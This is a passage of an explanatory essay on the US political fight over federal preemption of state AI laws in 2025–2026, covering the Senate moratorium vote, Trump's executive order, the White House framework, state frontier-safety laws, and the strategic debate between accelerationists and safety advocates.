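This solved the procedural problem but created a political one. Divided equally among the fifty states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a state the size of California could easily give up to keep its laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording also let states lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, an average of $840 million each. The Texas Tribune (2025) quoted her as saying that the measure held this money "hostage". The ban was weak if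 only the $500 million was at stake, but if Cantwell was right, it threatened internet connections in rural areas that mostly elect Republicans.

### The Republicans who broke away

Andreessen shared posts supporting the moratorium on state AI laws, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, begged Republicans on X to keep it. Meta, Microsoft and other large companies also wanted it, which made it difficult to present as a cause for start-ups. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quotes Sacks calling the moratorium the "correct small government position".

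Many conservatives have a different idea of small government, in which states make the decisions that affect their residents' lives. In a letter of 27 June, Republican governors (2025) from 17 states asked congressional leaders to remove the clause. The signatories included Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. They supported the rest of the bill and shared the president's aim of American dominance in AI. But their states had passed laws against sexual deepfakes, the unauthorised use of people's likenesses and chatbots that pass for human, and the moratorium would have suspended such protections while everyone waited for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also objected to supporters "burying" the clause in a huge bill "without a thoughtful public debate".

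Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had a local reason to oppose the ban, because her state had just passed a law protecting Nashville's country musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Josh Hawley of Missouri promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to get the ban out of the bill. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought that ten years "might be a little long", and Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating. Rand Paul of Kentucky said he would support an amendment to remove the ban. John Cornyn of Texas worried about how the ban would affect an AI law that his state's governor had just signed.

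These politicians publicly objected to the length of the ban, the danger to laws their own states had passed, and the lack of debate. None of them gave effective accelerationism or its insults as a reason. The movement's tactics therefore did more visible damage to its campaign than its vocabulary did. A narrower ban that covered only the development of frontier models would not have affected musicians, parents or most of the governors' laws, though it would also have given companies such as Meta much less.

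AI safety advocates were a small part of the opposition, a coalition that also included the Teamsters, the NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals and 40 state attorneys general. One safety group, the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI, paid for advertisements that reminded conservatives of warnings about AI from their own side, including some by Cruz.

### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

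On 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a shorter, five-year moratorium. It exempted state laws on subjects such as children's online safety, sexual images of children and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Cruz said Trump called it "a terrific agreement".

The exemption protected such laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to the wording reproduced in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a release by the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Suppose a state forbade social media companies to recommend videos about self-harm to children. Although this child-safety law looks exempt, it regulates a recommendation algorithm, which counts as an automated decision system, and a company could argue in court that the burden was undue.

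Supporters thought critics were reading too much into this. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* pointed out that the moratorium already spared laws that apply to everyone, such as those against deceptive business practices, and that the deal simply named some examples. This is a reasonable reading of the list, but the burden test remained. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, expected years of lawsuits over the test to produce a new patchwork, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

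Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. She said the text could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not oppose preemption itself, but said Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and online privacy. In a speech on the Senate floor, she listed AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead.

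Early on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against the amendment. The bill passed later that day, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

The Senate was much closer to an even split over the moratorium than the 99–1 vote suggests. Axios (2025) reported that after the deal collapsed, Cruz suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded one. Cruz then voted to remove his own proposal, and its other supporters had no reason to defend it once it was sure to fail. If all 47 Democrats had joined Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson, the moratorium's opponents would have had exactly the 51 votes they needed. The recorded vote still hurt the accelerationists, because anyone who later proposed a moratorium had to explain why almost every senator had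 rejected the last one.

Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse. He may have been right that lobbying changed Blackburn's mind, but accelerationists had lobbied too. They had tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which were popular, into a bill that would fail if more than three Republican senators opposed it. This gave each doubtful Republican a great deal of power over the bill.

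### The defence bill and the $10 million campaign

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee responsible for the original ban, promised after the vote to keep working for preemption. In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill. Trump publicly supported the idea. Hawley, Greene and Sanders, who had all opposed the July version, soon came out against it.

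A draft executive order that leaked on 19 November would have directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht interpreted the draft mainly as a way to put pressure on legislators. If Congress did nothing, state laws would remain in place, which suited opponents of preemption, but the threat of an order made inaction less comfortable. Leicht also noted a weakness in the plan, because nobody had published a federal bill for reluctant Republicans to support instead.

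Accelerationists also bought advertising. Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of the super PAC network Leading the Future, began a $10 million campaign for a national AI law. It runs advertisements about policy and, unlike a super PAC, does not have to disclose its donors. When the group was forming, Axios reported in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* that it would spend at least $10 million by the spring.

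In this campaign, accelerationists talked less about the evils of state regulation than they had in the summer, and more about a federal framework and competition with China. Public opinion gave them good reason to change. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, cite a survey from May 2025 in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. Opponents could easily run advertisements against a politician who voted to remove state rules without replacing them.

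The campaign's behaviour undercut its softer message. Leading the Future had not proposed any text for the federal law it wanted, so legislators could not tell how strict the law would be. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Axios they would "expose and challenge the misinformation being spread by ideological groups". According to Leicht, the network also mocked a large AI safety organisation as "the Germans" because of an inaccurate location label on X. The network had just chosen Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety bill, as its first electoral target. Leicht thought the change of message was real but reported that opponents of preemption suspected a trick, and the campaign's behaviour gave them reason to suspect one.

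On 26 November Rep. Matsui's office (2025) released a letter to the leaders of both parties opposing preemption in both the defence bill and the draft order. In early December House leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defence bill. The advertisements had not led to any vote on the question, and Congress passed the bill without preemption.

### The December executive order

Trump signed a version of the leaked order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of the most burdensome laws. States with laws on the list could lose broadband money left over after they had built their networks, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state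 laws with the powers they already had.

Sanders and Schneier wrote that the order had "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. This is an exaggeration, because an order cannot void a state law, and the legal arguments against the state laws were not obviously strong. One argument was that a state may not regulate commerce that takes place mostly elsewhere. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all those pigs in other states.

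The order could still discourage legislators. A small state might hesitate to pass a law if it expected to fight the Justice Department over it and to lose grants in the meantime. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), singles out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, under which companies must take reasonable care that AI systems used for important decisions do not treat people unfairly. Trump argued in the order that the law might force models to give false answers. By October 2026 Colorado had become the main test case in the courts, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

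Trump also used the order to ask Congress for help. He directed Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to draft "a uniform Federal regulatory framework for AI" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). He told them to leave alone several kinds of state law, including laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI. Child safety had been Blackburn's main concern in July.

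### What the White House asked Congress for

The White House published the resulting framework on 20 March 2026. DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counts 27 recommendations in four pages, and notes that Sacks's 130-day term expired a few days later. The framework was a list of requests with no legal force, and Congress would have to write the law.

It asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. Under the proposal, states could not regulate how companies develop AI models, because the White House considered this an interstate matter with consequences for national security. They also could not punish a developer when somebody else used its model to break the law, or burden people for doing something with AI that would be legal without it. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their protections for children and consumers.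 They would also decide where data centres could be built and how their own agencies used AI.

In return, the White House proposed federal measures to protect children, to stop the government from pressing AI companies to censor lawful speech, and to train workers. It also wanted to let companies test new AI products under lighter rules. It asked Congress to let the courts decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted works, as Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported. Existing agencies would enforce the rules, and Congress would not create a new regulator for AI.

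In May 2025 the House had voted to suspend nearly every state law on AI and put nothing in their place. Ten months later, the White House accepted that many state laws should survive and that Congress should pass some rules of its own. This was a large change overall, but a small one for frontier models. The framework called for security agencies to understand what the most powerful models could do, but it did not propose that developers publish safety plans, report accidents or submit to audits. States would have lost the power to require these measures, and Congress would not have required them either. The framework therefore offered very little to senators concerned about catastrophic risk, though it offered something to those who cared mainly about children.

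Blackburn's response suggests that the new approach could win over some former opponents. Two days before the framework came out, she released her own draft, the "TRUMP AMERICA AI Act", which also sought a single federal approach. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm, it generally reflected the same priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn wanted to repeal Section 230, which the technology industry would fight hard against. She would accept preemption, but on terms that many of its supporters did not want.

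Combining popular and unpopular measures was also risky. EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) said that child safety and job training measures might advance faster than preemption because both parties liked them. If Congress passed those measures separately, accelerationists would have less to offer in exchange for overriding state laws.

### Obernolte's second and third proposals

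Obernolte went further than the White House on 4 June 2026, when he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. He had previously defended a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal rules, but the draft proposed three years of preemption as part of a federal framework. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

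In July Obernolte and a fellow Republican, Scott Franklin of Florida, introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors. The bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and hire independent auditors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Smaller developers would have lighter duties. Accelerationists had fought much the same duties when state legislators proposed them, and Obernolte, who had championed the moratorium, was now proposing them as the national standard.

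### The state laws that passed anyway

While Congress argued about preemption, three large states enacted safety laws for frontier developers. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law, also by Scott Wiener, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, outside audits and duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe.

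New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the week after Trump's order. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June allowed fines of up to $10 million and forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's law.

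Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, four months after the White House had asked Congress to stop states from regulating frontier AI development. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Accelerationists had set out to stop such laws but stopped none of the three. Trump's order did not deter Hochul or the Illinois legislature, and it may have made signing more attractive to Democratic governors who wanted to be seen resisting him. But SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047, and Hochul gave up some of the strictest parts of RAISE. Industry pressure probably contributed to both outcomes. The campaign for preemption is less likely to have contributed, since Wiener had already settled on a lighter approach after the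 2024 veto.

The three laws also weaken the argument that a patchwork of state laws would crush small companies. New York's revenue threshold exempts almost every start-up, and a large developer can use much of the same safety framework in all three states. The argument is stronger for the many other state laws on hiring, chatbots, rents and deepfakes, which cover far more companies and differ more from one another.

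### Preemption in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a general preemption law. The Obernolte bills had not been enacted, the White House framework remained a set of recommendations, and the executive order could only threaten states with lawsuits and lost grants. The November midterms weakened the accelerationists' position. Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard could follow. Trump can veto any bill, so a federal law will probably need support from both parties, and Democrats will decide which proposals come to a vote.

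New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress meets.

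## October 2025 to spring 2026: The argument over confrontation and compromise

In October 2025, three months after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill, supporters of preemption began to argue openly about what to offer in return for it. On 2 October Dean Ball, who had recently left the White House, published a draft law that would block some state AI laws for three years and make AI companies disclose more about their models. Twelve days later David Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would help it and hurt start-ups. The two men had served in the same administration, and Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* describes Ball as the main staff drafter of its AI Action Plan. Both wanted Congress to restrain the states, but Ball was offering safety advocates more disclosure in return, while Sacks was trying to discredit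 them.

### How much regulation, and how to treat opponents

The dispute over confrontation and compromise mixes two questions: how much regulation an accelerationist can accept, and how to treat people who want more. Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, described the debate before May 2026 as a contest between accelerationists and doomers, and thought this simplified picture fairly accurate. But it obscures large differences in how people who would have accepted similar rules treated their opponents.

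The large companies wanted different things from preemption. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compares what they asked for when Trump's advisers were preparing the Action Plan. OpenAI wanted Congress to override state laws and put a "purely voluntary" framework in their place. Meta wanted to override any state law that conflicted with the administration's agenda. Google asked for a national frontier-model framework focused on national security. Ball went further than OpenAI by proposing compulsory disclosure, and Anton Leicht, whose essays on AI politics supported a deal, went further than Ball.

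Sacks's case suggests that a person's views on regulation may say little about how he treats opponents. According to *AI #138 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Sacks praised California's SB 53 as a good candidate for a national framework only a week before he attacked Anthropic, the only major AI company to have endorsed the law. Mowshowitz is a fierce critic of Sacks, but if this account is right, Sacks and Anthropic were close on policy when Sacks called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

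OpenAI combined a mild public position with rough tactics. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the company lobbied against SB 53, saying it preferred uniform federal rules. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to seven non-profits that had criticised it, and asked one of them, Encode, for its communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had opposed its restructuring after Elon Musk sued over the same issue, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

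Sriram Krishnan was sharply critical of safety advocates but told them what would earn his trust. Ball and Leicht wanted to work with them. Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future took the confrontational side on both questions, since they had fought even modest state bills and targeted the politicians who sponsored them.

A senator who might vote for preemption needs a bill with a safety rule she can defend at home, and she needs to know that the industry will not spend money against her for supporting that rule. Friendly talk alone gives her nothing to vote for. But even a written rule is not much use to her if she has just watched a super PAC attack a New York legislator for passing a similar one.

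### The case for confrontation

Brian Chau, the first director of Alliance for the Future, had set out the reasoning during the fight over California's earlier bill. "It is not enough to stop SB 1047," he wrote in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. He wanted federal law to forbid such bills, at least in the states, and had drafted a preemption bill with two co-authors, one of whom was Ball. Opponents of regulation have to win in fifty legislatures every year because its supporters need only one victory in a large state. It therefore makes sense for opponents to seek a permanent barrier while they have allies in power, as accelerationists did in October 2025. Even Leicht, who wanted them to compromise, acknowledged that a few tech-right officials had taken control of most decisions on technology policy and had held off stricter controls on exports to China.

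They also had reason to fear that one concession would lead to another. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose speech had provoked Sacks, replied that SB 53 was a lightweight bill that would "generate valuable evidence for future rules at the federal level". Clark meant this as reassurance, but an accelerationist could just as easily read it as notice that the first rule was there to prepare the way for the second. Nine months later Leicht, in *The Flood*, reported that leading safety groups expected the terms on offer to keep improving and therefore wanted to defeat early deals quickly. An offer to such opponents may only become the starting point for the next round of bargaining. But the states' demands also grew while accelerationists were refusing to concede anything. California required safety frameworks in 2025, and Illinois added annual audits in 2026.

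Another argument is that legislators who write rules too early will probably regulate the wrong things, and that early rules are hard to remove. Krishnan asked his readers to imagine someone in 1997 studying whether PageRank, the method behind Google's search engine, could help people make biological weapons, and deciding that search was a threat to mankind. He wrote that this person might easily have halted much technological progress and handed the lead to America's adversaries. Mowshowitz answered that almost nobody raised such alarms about search, whereas many people have raised them about AI, some long before it worked. Ball had a better answer in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the newsletter post that introduced his draft law. He thought the evidence that frontier models could give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology was already sufficient to justify modest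 rules; Google's early search engine gave nobody a comparable reason for concern.

Ball's proposal nevertheless illustrates the worry about permanence. Its bar on state laws would expire after three years, but the new federal duties would stay in force indefinitely. To keep the protection, accelerationists who accepted his terms would have to negotiate an extension with people who already had what they wanted.

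Finally, fear can stop a bill before anyone writes it. Leicht imagined how Leading the Future might use its money as a threat without spending it. Someone would call congressional offices, mention the $100 million and what Fairshake had done for crypto, and list organisations that the office should not meet. He reasoned that most offices would go along because so few voters care about frontier safety. There is no record of such calls, but Zeff found some fear of this kind among the movement's targets. Many non-profit leaders would speak to him that October only anonymously because they feared retaliation.

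Intimidation works best on people who have something to lose and no one to defend them. If legislators see a colleague survive an attack, or use it to raise money, they may conclude that the threat was not serious, and the movement then has fewer ways to persuade them.

### Krishnan's grievances

In a post published the same week as Sacks's, Krishnan explained more fully why people in the White House distrusted safety advocates. He said their organisations employed smart people, including friends of his, who did good technical work. But he thought the organisations "lack epistemic humility on their biases" and hired people who thought alike, which tainted their work. He asked how many of their employees put "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity, below 10%. He also asked why most forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depended on money from Open Philanthropy,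 a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, and similar funders. He urged the organisations to spend more time with people who sell and use AI, and with sceptics such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

The complaint about funding has some force. If one foundation supports the forecasters, the think tanks that cite them and the groups that lobby on the results, a congressional office may hear the same opinion from several sources and assume they are independent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, disagreed with much of the post but agreed that parts of the safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom, and that forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise. He also had some sympathy with Krishnan's position on open-source models.

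Mowshowitz was less persuaded. He said that hardly anyone else wanted to pay for forecasts, and noted that Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of AI's ability to do AI research. He also thought 10% was an unreasonable test, because people who consider a disaster unlikely seldom spend their careers preventing it. This explains why safety groups have such uniform views, but it doesn't make their estimates more reliable. A legislator can avoid the problem by choosing rules that don't depend on anyone's p(doom), such as a requirement to report serious accidents, which is useful whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50%.

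People disagreed about the purpose of Krishnan's post. Zeff reported it as one more attack on the safety movement, while Leicht thought it a measured statement of grievances and urged safety advocates to answer it seriously. The post left room for compromise on how to treat opponents, since it named things safety advocates could change, such as hiring more sceptics and finding other donors. But Krishnan did not name any regulation he would support in return.

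### Ball's offer

Ball's draft had two disclosure rules. Companies that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies whose language models had many monthly users would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend a model to behave, including any political or cultural slant they have given it and any changes they make for children.

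He used two thresholds because the rules suit different businesses. Character.AI runs popular companion chatbots but probably spends too little on research to fall under the safety rule. Parents might still want to know how its chatbots respond to a child who talks about self-harm. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily and plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. It has no public product to describe, but the public has an obvious interest in how it handles danger.

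In exchange, states could not enact AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. The bar protected only AI developers. A state could still regulate how therapists use chatbots, or keep chatbots out of schools, but could not order a developer to alter one for the state's residents. General laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection would still apply. So would the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, under which an injured person can sue a careless company. The bar was much narrower than the House moratorium.

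The draft, published as Ball (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, opens with a warning that AI systems "left ungoverned" can "amplify error, recklessness, or malice at digital speed". A year earlier, Ball had been drafting preemption with Chau. He still wanted to restrain the states, but now thought the industry should give something in return.

Under Ball's proposal, the industry would have given up little. He told companies that disclosure was about as modest a concession as they could hope for, and most frontier developers already wrote such documents. But SB 53 had just made the largest developers publish their safety frameworks, so Ball was asking safety advocates to give up state laws in return for something they largely had.

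Leicht saw this difficulty when he endorsed the exchange a week later. He thought the safety half would need at least light testing before release, or rules that supervise a whole company instead of one model at a time. He also thought safety advocates would have to accept preemption well beyond frontier safety and avoid adding other causes to the bill. He wanted the first talks to be private because each camp would see a public offer from the other as a sign of weakness. The lack of public negotiations therefore does not show that none took place.

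### The refusal

Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, by Shakeel Hashim, rejected the bargain that same month. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, so this was a view from within the safety movement. Hashim first argued that preemption would struggle to pass the Senate. Supporters of the moratorium had not found even 50 votes there, and an ordinary bill would probably need 60. If the four Republicans who had opposed the July version stayed opposed, preemption would need eleven Democrats. Democrats would ask for exemptions, first for child safety and then for other things, and each exemption would lose Republican votes.

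Hashim also objected that safety advocates would be abandoning their allies. Unions, child-safety groups and others had helped them defeat the moratorium, and Leicht's version of the deal would have overridden state laws that these groups cared about. Leicht expected public worries about jobs and children to push frontier safety aside, and concluded that safety advocates should settle while they could. Hashim accepted the forecast but argued that weaker safety advocates would need their allies more, and that no one would help a group that had abandoned its partners.

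Hashim countered with a proposal for federal law on frontier safety, perhaps including tests, in exchange for preempting state laws on those issues only. Ball, Leicht and Hashim thus all accepted some federal rules for frontier developers and some preemption. They differed mainly over whether to preempt state laws on matters such as discrimination and pricing as well. Hashim's version would have helped the largest AI developers somewhat, because it replaced several state safety laws with one federal law. It would have done almost nothing for a start-up that makes hiring software, and Andreessen Horowitz said it wanted to protect start-ups.

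### Leicht's case against stalling

Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made the fullest argument for the incremental approach. Faster, Please!'s *The Political Economy of AI* notes that he has worked as a lobbyist in Berlin and advised members of the German parliament. He favours rapid AI progress and wanted a bargain, so his predictions of what would happen without one were also arguments for making it.

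Leicht developed the case over three essays. In *The Devil You Know*, from October 2025, he warned accelerationists that by 2028 rivals could accuse Republicans of selling out American workers to technology billionaires. Politicians can drop an unpopular policy, he wrote, more easily than they can escape a reputation for associating with the wrong people. In *The Night Before Preemption*, from November 2025, he argued that time was against the accelerationists. He noted that a reported organiser of a new pro-safety super PAC had compared voting for preemption to voting for the Iraq War as an electoral liability.

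The third essay, *Failing the Future*, came out in April 2026. In it, Leicht granted that delay works well as long as the question is whether to regulate, but argued that it leaves accelerationists with no say in how. They might prefer, for instance, that the government strengthen society's defences against misuse of AI and leave the development of models alone, but they can hardly argue for this while denying that there is a problem or that any action is necessary. In Leicht's view, when a shocking incident finally forces Congress to act, its members will use whatever drafts other people have already written.

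Delay also puts the whole industry at risk, because without minimal rules one reckless company can turn the public against every AI company. Leicht estimated that widely available models trail the best ones by about nine months, and thought serious misuse before the next presidential election was quite plausible. The benefits of AI are less visible than the harms. A worker who loses a job to AI usually knows the reason, but a patient who gets an earlier diagnosis may never learn that AI was involved.

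His last point was about the 2028 presidential primaries, in which candidates have to appeal to their party's most committed voters. He asked accelerationists to imagine a debate in which Josh Hawley or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez calls for a pause in AI to protect American lives and jobs. If Congress has passed nothing, a moderate on the same stage has no record to point to and may give in or lose.

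This argument depends on broad regulation being inevitable, which Leicht treats as obvious. Even if he is right, accelerationists may still benefit from delaying it. In October 2025 he had urged safety advocates not to wait for the midterms because fifteen months was a long time measured in generations of AI models. By the same measure, accelerationists who hold off regulation for two years gain a great deal, even if the law that finally passes is a bad one.

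### What he wanted instead

Leicht's first remedy was a substantive message. He wanted accelerationists to start drafting and polling at once to find out what their moderate should say in that debate, including what the country would do about the risks if it did not pause. He admitted that he didn't know the answer himself, which is a large gap because the rest of the plan depends on it.

Next he wanted Congress to pass a law in 2027 that moderates could sponsor and boast about. Accelerationists would have to seek a bill that would let their allies withstand the populists, rather than the least intrusive bill possible. At a minimum he expected it to include help for workers and oversight by independent third parties. Accelerationists could still open with a weaker offer, but they should not make their allies vote publicly to water the bill down, because those allies would later have to campaign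 on it. In October he had suggested trading narrow safety rules for preemption. By April he thought accelerationists would have to concede more, as one would expect if he was right that they were losing ground.

His third remedy was to spend political money supporting friendly moderates instead of attacking critics. When two super PACs fight over the same district, much of their spending cancels out, and voters see a choice between being for AI and against it. Leicht did not expect Leading the Future to change, but he hoped other donors who wanted fast progress and disliked the "bluster" would set up separate funds.

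This advice conflicts with his warning that populists would use technology money against any moderate who took it, since they could cite a friendly donation in an advertisement as easily as a hostile one. More generous spending might help a moderate who already had a popular position on AI, but it would not provide one, so the third remedy depends on the first two.

### OpenAI's blueprint

Leicht wrote *Failing the Future* partly in response to an *Industrial Policy Blueprint* that OpenAI had just released. As he describes it, the company proposed sweeping changes to prepare society for uninterrupted AI progress, with few restrictions on AI itself and much more effort to help people and institutions cope. The blueprint included ideas popular with populists, such as transfer payments and a shorter working week. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, told Politico that the company now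 wanted to be for something.

This was a change from 2025, when OpenAI had asked for federal preemption and a voluntary framework. Leicht still regarded the blueprint as accelerationist, because it aimed to let AI develop as fast as possible, and as self-interested, because it moved the burden of adjustment from OpenAI to the government. Self-interest need not count against the blueprint, since a company can propose a good policy for selfish reasons, and Leicht was himself asking accelerationists to work out which rules served their own interests. He thought the blueprint more useful than the White House's legislative framework of March 2026, which he read mainly as a list of other people's ideas that its drafters would tolerate.

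He also took seriously the view that OpenAI's blueprint was a "fig leaf", published to calm employees who knew little about the company's lobbying and to assure politicians that it was not against everything, while the lobbying went on as before. He noted that accelerationists in Illinois had called for regulation of how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, and he considered this a coded request for protection from lawsuits. Helena's *Charting a Third Way for AI* makes a similar complaint about accelerationists in general, that their political spending does not reflect their kind words about safeguards.

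Leading the Future's spending is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it looks, because Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave the network his own money. Helena acknowledges that OpenAI had not funded it directly. A president's donations are some evidence of a company's views, but people in a large company can want different things. Leicht had complained in November that OpenAI and its rivals were saying so little in public about preemption that observers would assume Brockman's super PAC represented their views. The blueprint partly addressed that complaint.

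The blueprint was not a bill, however, and transfer payments and shorter working weeks would mostly require other people to act. OpenAI would give much better evidence of a turn towards compromise if it supported a specific law that went against its interests, or publicly objected to attacks on legislators who had passed one. The blueprint does show that by April 2026 OpenAI thought simple opposition to regulation looked bad. Leicht thought the cynical reading was likely.

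### The bargain reaches Congress

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill much like the one Leicht had wanted. It would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, as Leicht summarised it in *The Flood*, the draft would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal ones, make them easier to enforce, and give the government's AI testing centre more money and authority. This was a better offer to safety advocates than Ball's had been.

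The most prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which has ties to the pro-safety super PAC network Public First, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht wrote that the ads ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children. He acknowledged that he had liked the draft, and he feared that other politicians would now avoid proposing anything new. Although Trahan had offered much of what safety advocates wanted, ARI was as confrontational as the accelerationist group Leading the Future had been toward Alex Bores.

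ARI's written policy was less absolute than its advertisements. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts preemption only after Congress creates strong federal oversight, and only for the functions the federal government takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. That is close to Hashim's counter-offer. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) took a similar view of the draft, calling it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. The disagreement was still about the breadth of preemption, as it had been the previous October.

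By then Leicht had begun addressing his advice to the safety movement. He warned in *The Flood* that employees of AI companies would soon have fortunes to give away, and that nearly all the money would go through a few organisations committed to a single strategy. He wanted many separate funds with different politics, much as he had told accelerationists in April. He and Ball also kept working together. Leicht's newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, published their joint essay, *Betting on Humans*, on the day Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The essay was about AI and jobs, one of the subjects on which Leicht had said accelerationists needed a policy.

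### Which predictions held up by December 2026

Accelerationists who thought in October 2025 that they held power were right, but they did not use it to pass a law before Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The administration had also become a less dependable ally. In mid-2026, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that the movement's bet on Trump had backfired. Leicht had been right to say that accelerationists were near the height of their public influence and should use that influence to bargain.

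He was also right that more voters would come to care. Gage cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined two subjects, and someone angry about a data centre next door may have no opinion on frontier models. But the result is far from the low salience that had made Fairshake's job easy.

Leicht's record on money is mixed. He doubted that Leading the Future could repeat Fairshake's success, and Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. But Bores still lost his primary, and Leicht conceded that nobody had convincingly explained why. He found that heavy spending by both sides was scaring politicians away from AI, and that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take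 no position on it. The spending therefore partly worked as a deterrent, although it discouraged the industry's friends as well as its critics. Leicht was wrong to think that safety money could not match the accelerationists'. By Gage's count, super PACs for safety and for left-wing populism together spent $44.4 million on the midterms, against $27.9 million from the tech right.

He had based his appeal to safety advocates on the prediction that rising public concern would push frontier safety off the agenda in favour of jobs and children. That has been his least accurate prediction so far, since the bill Obernolte introduced in July 2026 dealt specifically with frontier models and would require independent audits. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests why the two kinds of concern might help each other. It quotes an organiser who said that people's everyday worries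 about AI don't mean "that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

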